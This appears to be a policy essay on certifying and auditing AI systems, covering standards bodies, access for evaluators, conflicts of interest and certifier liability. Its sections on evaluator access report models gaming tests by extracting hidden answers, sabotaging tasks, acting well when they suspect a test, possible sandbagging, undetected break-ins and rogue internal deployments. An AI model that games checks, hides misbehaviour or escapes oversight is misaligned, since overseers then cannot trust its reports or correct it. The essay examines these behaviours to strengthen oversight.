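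The best-documented dispute on the committee was over an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who worked on both the European and international committees, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. Other members objected, and the argument delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission eventually ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it mainly addresses risks to the organization, whereas the act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

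Despite their numbers, the companies didn't win that fight, partly because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard. This power checks industry, but it works better against a standard that contradicts the act than against one that is merely undemanding. The act requires developers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level without saying what that level is, so an official would have trouble proving that a vague standard allowed too much risk.

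Outsiders still can't see who argued for what. On November 27, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had argued in February that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organizations.

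### Three private rulebooks

Outside the AI Act, companies and evaluators already use criteria that private bodies wrote. Three of them show how much a "pass" can vary.

| Criteria | Who wrote them | Who pays for the work | What meeting them shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | An international committee of national delegations | National standards bodies, buyers of the standard and the experts' employers | A company has a system for managing its AI risks |
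| AEF-1 (2025) | The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that includes METR and Transluce | The evaluators, mostly nonprofits and academic groups that rely on grants and donations | An evaluation met minimum conditions for independence, access and openness |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, with outside advisers | AIUC's investors and customers | An AI agent met requirements on matters such as security, privacy and reliability, and went through technical tests |

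ISO/IEC 42001 is the most widely recognized standard. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Microsoft employee edited it and a Huawei executive chaired the committee responsible. The audit firm Schellman certified Anthropic under the standard in January 2025. The certificate shows that Anthropic has procedures for identifying and handling AI risks, but not whether any of its models would help someone build a weapon, because the standard sets no limit on that.

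AEF-1 applies to the evaluation rather than to the developer or its model, so a model could perform terribly in an evaluation that met every condition. The evaluators who wrote AEF-1 stand to gain from generous access and freedom to publish, which make their work easier and more valuable. Developers have a competing account of good practice from the Frontier Model Forum, which they fund. It describes outside assessments as something to carry out "where appropriate", which leaves more of the decision to the company.

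AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying a product. Auditors examine the company that offers the agent, and testers regularly attack the agent to see whether it leaks data or takes harmful actions. AIUC also sells insurance, so it has a reason to keep the criteria strict, at least if it bears some of the losses. But it earns more if many companies get certified, and its early investors included one of Anthropic's co-founders.

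Schellman audits companies against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. A hospital that trusts Schellman would still need to ask which criteria the firm had used.

Governments can write criteria too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes in nine countries and the EU, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which is only guidance. Public bodies have no product to sell, but they may favor companies from their own countries. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors some freedom to choose their own measures, so that they don't just check the ones a developer has picked. A nonprofit would oversee the auditors, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards.

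### The boiler part that a competitor had condemned

An American case shows what a company can do with a seat on a standards committee. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, writes safety rules for boilers, and by the early 1970s most states had made those rules law. One rule required a heating boiler to have a device that cut off its fuel before the water fell too low, since a boiler that runs dry can explode.

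McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a short time delay, so that water moving around inside the boiler wouldn't shut it down unnecessarily. In 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rule. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff could include a time delay, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin because he chaired the subcommittee, and he wrote the reply.

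The reply, on ASME's letterhead, warned that with a time delay there was no assurance that the water wouldn't fall to a dangerous level. This was misleading because a device with a delay could comply if it was mounted high enough to cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the safety code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter in 1972 from a former customer and asked ASME to correct it. James had by then become chairman of the subcommittee. He stayed out of the formal decision but helped write a key sentence of the new reply. In it, ASME conceded that the code didn't ban time delays, but customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel's business eventually failed. The company found out about James's part only after *The Wall Street Journal* wrote about the dispute in 1974.

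Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. McDonnell & Miller's owner and the insurer settled for a total of $800,000, but ASME went to trial. The jury put the damage at $3.3 million. After subtracting the settlements and tripling the rest, as antitrust law then required, the trial judge ordered ASME to pay $7.5 million. An appeals court agreed that ASME was liable but told the trial court to reconsider the amount.

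ASME argued that it had gained nothing from the scheme and that its leaders hadn't approved it. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. Customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME, and the men behind it had used authority that ASME gave them. The majority also reasoned that such liability would make standards bodies take more care to stop their volunteers from abusing their positions. The dissenters thought it unfair to impose heavy damages on a nonprofit for a plan meant to benefit someone else.

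Congress softened the rule in 2004. A standards body that notifies the authorities of its activities now generally owes only actual damages, though companies that misuse the process can still owe triple that amount. An American group that writes AI criteria could still face a similar lawsuit if a member used an official interpretation to harm a rival and the rival discovered who had written it.

The scheme was effective because the letter about Hydrolevel's device raised a genuine safety concern. AI leaves even more room for such schemes, because experts still disagree about how to test whether a model's safeguards are adequate, whereas engineers could check a boiler's water level when the fuel stopped.

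### Does safety licensing protect large developers?

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. He made the same charge in 2026 about Dario Amodei's November proposal for mandatory outside testing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained in November 2025 that people were using frightening studies to regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released many such models, so he had a stake too.

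The economic argument behind these accusations starts with fixed costs. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for each high-risk system. In a 2021 study for the Commission, the think tank CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would also need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A start-up with €2 million in annual revenue that paid €250,000 for a quality system and €30,000 for its only product would spend 14 percent of its revenue. A company with €2 billion in revenue and 20 such products would spend less than 0.2 percent, even if its quality system cost ten times as much.

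Such costs can change a market. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the law took effect, and that the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Large technology companies had lobbied hard against the GDPR, so a rule can protect big companies even if they opposed it.

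Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor how people use those copies, repair them remotely or take them back. A certificate that requires continuous monitoring or the ability to shut the model down would exclude these models, however much the developer spent. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, originally worried open-weight developers for this reason. Legislators later limited its shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

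Excluding open-weight models could be a mistake even if it isn't the result of regulatory capture. Developers can't withdraw these models after release, which is dangerous if a model can help someone start an epidemic. But requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model that lacks this ability protects nobody and removes a cheap competitor. Criteria based on what a model can do would separate these cases better than criteria based on how its developer distributes it.

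### Who is exempt, and who has lobbied

Supporters of frontier AI laws reply that start-ups mostly don't have to comply. Amodei answered Sacks in 2025 by pointing out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. The FRONTIER Act's strictest tier also applies only to developers with billions in revenue and spending.

The price of an audit is a small obstacle for companies above these thresholds. For a developer with $600 million in revenue, a $2 million audit would cost a third of 1 percent of revenue, probably far less than it spends on computing. Delays and unpredictable demands from certifiers would hurt such a company more than the price would, especially if it sold only one model and its larger rivals sold several.

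A fixed computing threshold gradually covers more developers as training gets cheaper. If the cost of computing fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $24 million in four years. A revenue threshold avoids much of this problem. But customers and insurers may still demand a certificate from a start-up that the law exempts.

The argument about start-ups applies better to the EU's high-risk rules, which have no general exemption for small companies. According to the text from the Future of Life Institute, the 2026 amendments reduce the burden on small companies by letting them use a simplified form for technical documents, which notified bodies must accept, and by scaling quality systems to a company's size. The amendments don't lower the level of safety the product has to reach.

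Another reply is that large developers have often fought the rules that supposedly protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigns against strict state AI laws. This opposition makes it hard to describe frontier regulation as a project of the whole industry. But one company may still want a rule because its rivals would find it harder to follow. A developer that already pays for extensive testing would lose little from a law that required the same of its rivals.

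Large companies can also benefit from weak criteria. In 2023, after speakers at a Senate hearing proposed licensing AI, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute warned that licensing might become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on without real liability. The push for ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe fits her warning better than Sacks's. The companies involved wanted a standard they already knew and could easily meet, and a more demanding one would have kept out start-ups more effectively.

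OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, possibly because it thinks the bill would prevent disasters, expects smaller rivals to struggle with it, or prefers it to stricter state laws that the bill would override.

### How to tell capture from caution

A company's public support for a rule doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Its reaction to a cheaper way of reaching the same level of safety would reveal more. Suppose a government offered to pay for small developers' audits and give every company free access to good tests. A company worried about safety should welcome this, while one that wanted to burden its competitors would have a reason to oppose it.

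Drafting records would help show how companies influence the criteria. If a company's employees repeatedly proposed requirements that their own products already met and their rivals' did not, with little evidence that the requirements reduced harm, that would suggest the kind of capture that harmed Hydrolevel. If they mostly proposed turning requirements into recommendations, West's worry would be more plausible. Researchers would need to know whom each expert worked for, and JTC 21's confidentiality rules make that difficult to find out.

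Once certifiers have made enough decisions, researchers could also examine whom they refuse. Suppose certifiers refuse 40 percent of small developers' systems and 10 percent of large developers' systems. The difference may arise because small developers take fewer precautions. To find out, testers who don't know who built each system could measure how often it causes harm. If the refused systems from small developers caused no more harm than the approved systems from large ones, the criteria would be favoring developers for their size. If approved and refused systems both caused harm often and at similar rates, the criteria would be too weak to protect anyone.

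Studies of how many companies enter and leave the market would show whether the rules reduce competition, but not whether anyone intended that. They would also need a comparison, since the cost of training could drive out small developers even without regulation. Europe's staggered dates offer one, because the rules apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, from December 2027 and to AI in products eight months later. Companies will start preparing before both dates, so researchers would need to begin collecting data well before the rules take effect.

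## What the certifier is allowed to see

A certifier can apply its criteria only to what the developer lets it examine. Anyone who can type questions into the medical chatbot from the first section can measure how often it gives dangerous advice about drug doses. But they can't learn that way whether the developer's staff had warned about the problem, or whether engineers inside the company use a more capable version with the filters turned off. If the criteria cover those matters, a certifier that can't investigate them has to take the developer's word or leave them out of its assessment.

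In frontier AI, the developer usually decides how much outsiders can see. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most evaluators got only the access ordinary users have. A few got more, usually under confidential contracts negotiated one at a time.

### Which claims need which access

| What the certifier can see | What it can help establish | What the certifier may still miss |
|---|---|---|
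| The public interface | How often users get dangerous answers | What the model could do if someone got around its safeguards |
| Versions without safeguards | The worst the model can do | How well the safeguards work in the product on sale |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it cheated, or behaved well because it suspected a test | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model is hiding an ability | Patterns that researchers can't yet interpret |
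| Staff and records of decisions | Whether the company follows its own rules | What staff don't know or won't say |
| Incident records | How the model has misbehaved in real use | Incidents the developer never noticed |
| Internal deployments | The risk from models that only the developer uses | Systems the developer hasn't disclosed |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A certifier who has them can train the model a little more and see whether it then shows an ability it had seemed to lack.

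More privileged access can spoil some tests. Suppose a certifier wants to know whether a developer would notice a criminal who splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and sends them from several accounts. The certifier has to look like an ordinary customer, because special treatment would make the result unreliable.

A developer's incident records include only the incidents it noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody noticed at the time, and Anthropic found the break-ins when it reviewed its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these cases only because the companies chose to report them.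 (Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers.) If a certifier had asked Anthropic for a list of incidents that spring, the list would presumably have omitted the break-ins, so certifiers also need the underlying logs.

### The same pass from two certifiers

Suppose a developer wants a certificate that its coding agent sabotages fewer than 1 in 100 of the tasks people give it. Two certifiers each run the same 1,000 tasks, all designed to tempt the agent, and neither sees any sabotage. By the rule of thumb from the first section, each can be 95 percent confident that the true sabotage rate on such tasks is below 0.3 percent.

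The first certifier has only the public interface, and issues a pass.

The second certifier can also read the agent's reasoning. In 520 of the tasks, the agent wrote that it was probably being tested. Its good behavior there may show only that it behaves when it thinks someone is watching. If the certifier sets those tasks aside, 480 clean results remain, and the limit rises to about 0.6 percent. Even that may be too low, because the agent may have suspected a test in some of the other tasks without writing it down.

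The second certifier then examines the developer's records of its own use of the agent. In the past month the agent carried out 200,000 real tasks, and staff confirmed 40 cases of sabotage. That is 1 in 5,000, far below the limit, so the second certifier also passes the agent.

A hospital that sees only the word "passed" would treat the two certificates alike, even though the second certifier knows that the agent has sabotaged real work at least 40 times and the first does not. If both certifiers published everything they found, the developer that opened its records would look worse than one that kept them closed. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer shallow audits unless each certificate states what the certifier could see.

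The figure of 520 comes from a real test described in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The evaluator Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52 percent of the samples with that incentive, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized a safety test, compared with none of the samples without it.

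### What evaluators saw, and who checked their reports

Early access was often brief. In February 2025, METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Evaluators also face strict limits on the number of questions they can ask, and companies that change the model partway through the evaluation.

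A few evaluators then got deeper access. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning since GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, OpenAI also gave METR a version without guardrails and information about incidents inside the company.

Even so, METR (2026) could not measure that model's abilities reliably. It wanted to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying partly on the general trend in AI and partly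 on test scores that OpenAI supplied.

METR also could not rule out that future models will learn to hide their misbehavior. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehavior. A later model with a cleaner record might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. According to METR, a traditional test before release can't determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

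Apollo had a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Preliminary tests found no egregious misbehavior, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, according to the statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to hide such suspicions better, and notes that evaluators can read a model's reasoning only when its developer chooses to share it.

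METR reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments of Opus 4.6 instead of repeating the tests. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of the model's misbehavior leading to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it had seen minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment missed. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a section about whether the model could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted, based on evidence from elsewhere, that the risk was very low, but it called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, a distinction that would be hard to express in a pass-or-fail verdict.

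Developers have often had a say over what evaluators publish. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to submit publications for written approval, and treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews submissions for confidentiality and factual accuracy. After OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5, METR removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, among other things. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone.

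METR gave the same account of its GPT-5.6 Sol report, but added that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It also said the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Taking no money isn't enough

Apollo Research generally asks to be paid the market rate but never accepts a fee that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept a significant amount of free computing from developers. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so no developer could threaten it by withholding a fee.

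A developer could still withhold the model, and testing its public products isn't always enough to assess the risk. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR needed this access to conclude that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

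The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact their own confidential information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions about risk.

A company could also leave the project silently before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would not have known.

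METR said the reason for these terms was that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, which it said affected both the design of the project and smaller judgments. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each choice can be defended, but all of them favored the companies, even though none of the companies had paid METR.

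A legal right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers, would prevent a developer from cutting off access halfway through an assessment because of unwelcome questions. The developer could still choose another verifier next time.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors could draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about one part of it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's main chatbot is well protected, while a version made for one large customer has far fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit could have missed.

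At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It tests several versions, can switch off some safeguards and reads a limited amount of private material, but largely trusts what the company says. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps in the company's documents. A typical conclusion would be that the team found no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits at this level.

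At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the auditors work for months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They interview staff, read records of past incidents and release decisions, rerun some of the company's tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. But the auditors assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

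At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, auditors stay for years, see the models' weights and may examine any system or decision. They also account for the company's computing power, much as a financial auditor accounts for cash, so a large undisclosed training run would leave an unexplained gap. Someone other than the developer must pay the auditors. A very determined company might still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

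At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, the auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking a US-China agreement on AI safety. Even these auditors could miss a wholly new method of evasion.

An audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that. Brundage and colleagues call these loose estimates, and the last one looks low for permanent teams with free access to a frontier developer. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026.

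Apollo's current work inside OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in length and closeness, but it covers a narrower question than a full audit. In the earlier example, the certifier with only the public interface fell short of even AAL-1, and the certifier with the company's records had part of what AAL-2 requires. If each certifier had to print its level beside the word "passed", the hospital could at least tell the certificates apart.

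### Former colleagues and their shares

Some of the best-qualified evaluators come from AI companies and may still own shares in them. If an unfavorable report lowered a developer's stock price by 5 percent, an evaluator who owned $2 million of that stock would lose $100,000.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, sold all of her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest. When she left, she had also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, though she has since written that the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable. A public list of evaluators' shareholdings wouldn't reveal such an agreement, so evaluators should have to disclose these agreements too.

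Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on evaluations of that company. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company they audit. Others on the team could keep their shares if they disclosed them.

One proposal would require a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. If a long wait would rule out someone with rare skills, that person could do a narrow technical job for the audit without leading it. This is a reasonable compromise, but a lead auditor who doesn't understand the technical work may sign whatever the developer's former employee concludes.

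Another of their rules is that an audit firm shouldn't depend heavily on any one client, but the limits used in finance fit poorly in such a small industry. Under financial rules, a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees is often a concern. A certifier that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit for AI, or auditors who also have clients outside frontier AI.

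### Why developers limit access, and what might reassure them

A thief who stole the weights could run the model without any of its safeguards, and details of a new training method could be worth billions to a rival that uses the same auditor.

Outside testers can also make mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2026 that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills, had misconfigured a test environment and let models reach the public internet. METR had two security incidents that year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Developers have had serious lapses too, so these incidents are a reason to grant access carefully rather than deny it.

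The law can also limit what a certifier sees. Privacy rules may restrict who can see training data, and export controls may stop foreign auditors from seeing some technical details. A developer's lawyers will worry that a written list of its failings could end up in court.

Companies in other industries already let outsiders see valuable secrets. Before a merger, for instance, a "clean team" may examine the other company's confidential data but stay out of decisions where that data could be misused. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work at the developer's offices or on computers the developer monitors. Auditors also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides the model from the tester and the questions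 from the developer, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only a few of its own staff see the most sensitive information. That should reduce leaks between rival developers, but it also means fewer colleagues can challenge a mistaken conclusion.

A published report can leave out a company's secrets and still give the auditor's verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and a shorter version to the public. The auditor can compare the two and state whether the missing parts would change a reader's view. METR included such a statement in its report on the four companies. Auditors should also list what they asked for and didn't get, so that readers can tell whether an auditor found no problems or wasn't allowed to look for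 them.

Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues similarly want AI auditors to count it against a developer if it refuses access without good reason, with an independent body to settle disputes about what was reasonable. A developer in a voluntary program could respond by leaving, which METR's pilot allowed.

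## What happens to a certifier that is wrong

A certifier with full access can still pass a dangerous system. If people are hurt, they may sue the certifier, an inspector may go through its files, the government may take away its license, and its clients may leave. These threats give a certifier a reason to avoid mistakes, but they may make it more cautious without making it better at its job.

The certifiers in an earlier example pass 20 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones. If one of them assesses 100 systems, 20 of them unsafe, it wrongly passes 4 and wrongly fails 8. Better tests might reduce the wrong passes to 2 without increasing the wrong failures. Requiring higher scores on the old tests could also reduce the wrong passes to 2, but the certifier might then fail 24 safe systems.

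Courts will rarely notice when a certifier wrongly withholds a certificate, because people sue over systems that passed. Patients who would have benefited from a medical chatbot that never got its certificate don't know that it would have helped them.

### Ratings as free speech

Before anyone can win a lawsuit against a certifier, a court has to decide whom the certifier owed a duty of care. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* asks whether AI auditors should answer for faulty audits only to their clients or also "as public fiduciaries". European courts disagreed on a similar question in the breast implant cases. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher thinks the insurance probably covers claims by developers, not by people injured by a certified product.

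American credit rating agencies had a stronger defense. For decades they argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects a newspaper editorial. Courts that agreed required plaintiffs to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, so carelessness wasn't enough. Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994, sued S&P for about $2 billion over its favorable ratings. The county settled for $140,000.

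The rating agencies' First Amendment defense weakened after the financial crisis. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings that the agencies had provided only to a select group of investors. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The department alleged that S&P had falsely told investors that its ratings were independent of its business interests.

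In February 2015, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle with the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for $864 million. Neither company admitted breaking the law, but S&P conceded that it had timed updates to its rating models partly out of concern for its relationships with issuers.

The Moody's settlement came about ten years after many of the ratings and was smaller than the company's profit for 2015 alone. A manager deciding in 2006 whether to upset a large client would have had little reason to worry about such a settlement. S&P had claimed that the government sued it in retaliation for downgrading US debt in 2011. S&P acknowledged in its settlement that it had found no evidence of this, but a certifier that has to judge the government's own work could reasonably fear a retaliatory lawsuit.

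### Did more liability improve ratings?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act. They found that the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings afterwards, and that their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies seem to have become more cautious without assessing bonds more carefully. But the act also changed many other things about the agencies, and the economy was recovering, so lawsuits may not be the whole explanation.

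Another part of the act made agencies liable as experts for ratings that issuers included in their official offering documents. The agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many asset-backed bonds, so public sales of these bonds stalled, and within days the SEC said it would not enforce its requirement.

The rating agencies' refusal is probably the best evidence that certifiers will refuse a liability they dislike. But the agencies lost little by refusing, since they could go on selling ratings, which investors could still read elsewhere. An organization that exists to certify AI would have to give up its main business to do the same.

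### The immunity clause in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would largely remove the threat of lawsuits for licensed verifiers (IVOs). Under the U.S. House text, an IVO is immune from all claims under federal or state law for losses that result from or relate to a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only condition is that the IVO held a license at the time of the assessment, so it would keep its immunity for that work even if the government later revoked the license. This broad wording might also stop a developer from suing its own IVO for missing the danger.

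The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that, as the National Law Review explains, protects companies that supply countermeasures in a public health emergency. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness isn't enough, so this standard is harder to meet than the one courts applied to people suing rating agencies.

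Victims would have to prove both the misconduct and its role in the injury by "clear and convincing evidence", whereas most civil plaintiffs need to show only that their version is more likely true than not. An IVO that met its obligations under the bill and followed the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct. An IVO that lied in its report would lose this protection, because the bill forbids knowing misrepresentations.

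A few hypothetical cases show how narrow the exception is.

| What the IVO did | What happened | Could the victims sue the IVO? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessly missed a fault | 60 people died | No |
| Knowingly hid a failed test | 60 people died | Yes, if they had clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct |
| Knowingly hid a failed test | A cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody | No |
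| Carelessly missed a fault | 40 people died and nobody else was hurt | Possibly, under state law |

The last case falls outside the immunity because 40 deaths are below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. An IVO could therefore be better protected in court after a larger disaster. The annual auditor has no immunity after a disaster of either size.

Victims would also struggle to gather evidence. They couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until it had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled. The assessment reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, so a family might have to argue willful misconduct from the redacted report on the developer's website.

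### Would anyone certify without it?

Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. If courts would make the IVO pay for all the damage, its expected liability is $10 million a year, twice its fee. Insurers currently offer specialist AI policies of at most $50 million, so the IVO couldn't insure most of the risk. A large accounting firm would probably turn the work down.

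A start-up with $2 million in the bank might accept unlimited liability, because it can't lose more than it has. Certifiers with more to lose could be driven away, leaving developers with the ones that have the least. This is a better argument for limiting liability than the claim that nobody would do the work.

But a legislature could limit liability without abolishing it. If a careless IVO owed victims no more than ten times its annual fee, the most it could owe in this example would be $50 million, and its expected cost would be at most $50,000 a year. Insurers could cover that, and a $50 million loss would still hurt. Germany already caps what most careless auditors owe the companies that hired them. After the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, it raised the caps and removed them for gross negligence.

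A cap that low would not come close to compensating the victims of a $10 billion disaster. They could still sue the developer, but it might be bankrupt. The PREP Act pairs immunity for manufacturers with a federal compensation program for seriously injured people. Representative Trahan's office mentions neither a comparable program nor the immunity itself in its summary of the FRONTIER Act.

Immunity also removes a source of information. The S&P case brought out internal messages and an agreed statement of facts that the company would never have volunteered. After an AI disaster, the public would want to know what the certifier knew, and the bill would leave finding out mostly to the government that licensed the certifier.

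*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that under Illinois's audit law, only the uncertain prospect of liability will discourage developers from hiring rubber-stamp auditors. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of that prospect for IVOs and rely instead on the threat of losing their licenses. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and believes that an IVO must do rigorous work or lose its license. He adds that no developer wants to hire an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers may mind slowness much more than leniency, so the rigor of audits would depend almost entirely on the government's willingness to revoke licenses.

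### Langenbucher's case against strict liability

Some scholars want certifiers to face more liability than other businesses do. Under strict liability, a certifier pays when its certificate turns out to be wrong, even if the certifier was careful. Courts then don't have to decide what a careful certifier would have done, which helps when hardly anyone knows. Supporters of strict liability for financial gatekeepers, including Frank Partnoy, have usually combined it with a limit on how much the gatekeeper must pay.

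Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI certifiers. Financial auditors already risk what a 1931 judgment called liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". If an auditor can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones, it has to charge them all for the average risk. Honest companies then pay for the frauds, and some may leave the market. Neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after Enron and Wirecard.

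She thinks these problems are worse in AI. Accountants broadly agree on what a "material" error is, but AI researchers and lawyers still argue about what "fair" or "explainable" means. An AI certifier often has to predict how a system will behave, and the benchmark for judging that prediction may not exist until later. The public tends to read a certificate as approval of the whole product, even though the certifier may have checked only one aspect, such as bias. The certifier often has limited access to the model and the data, so the developer can usually prevent harm more cheaply. A certifier that had to pay for every mistake might demand useless precautions.

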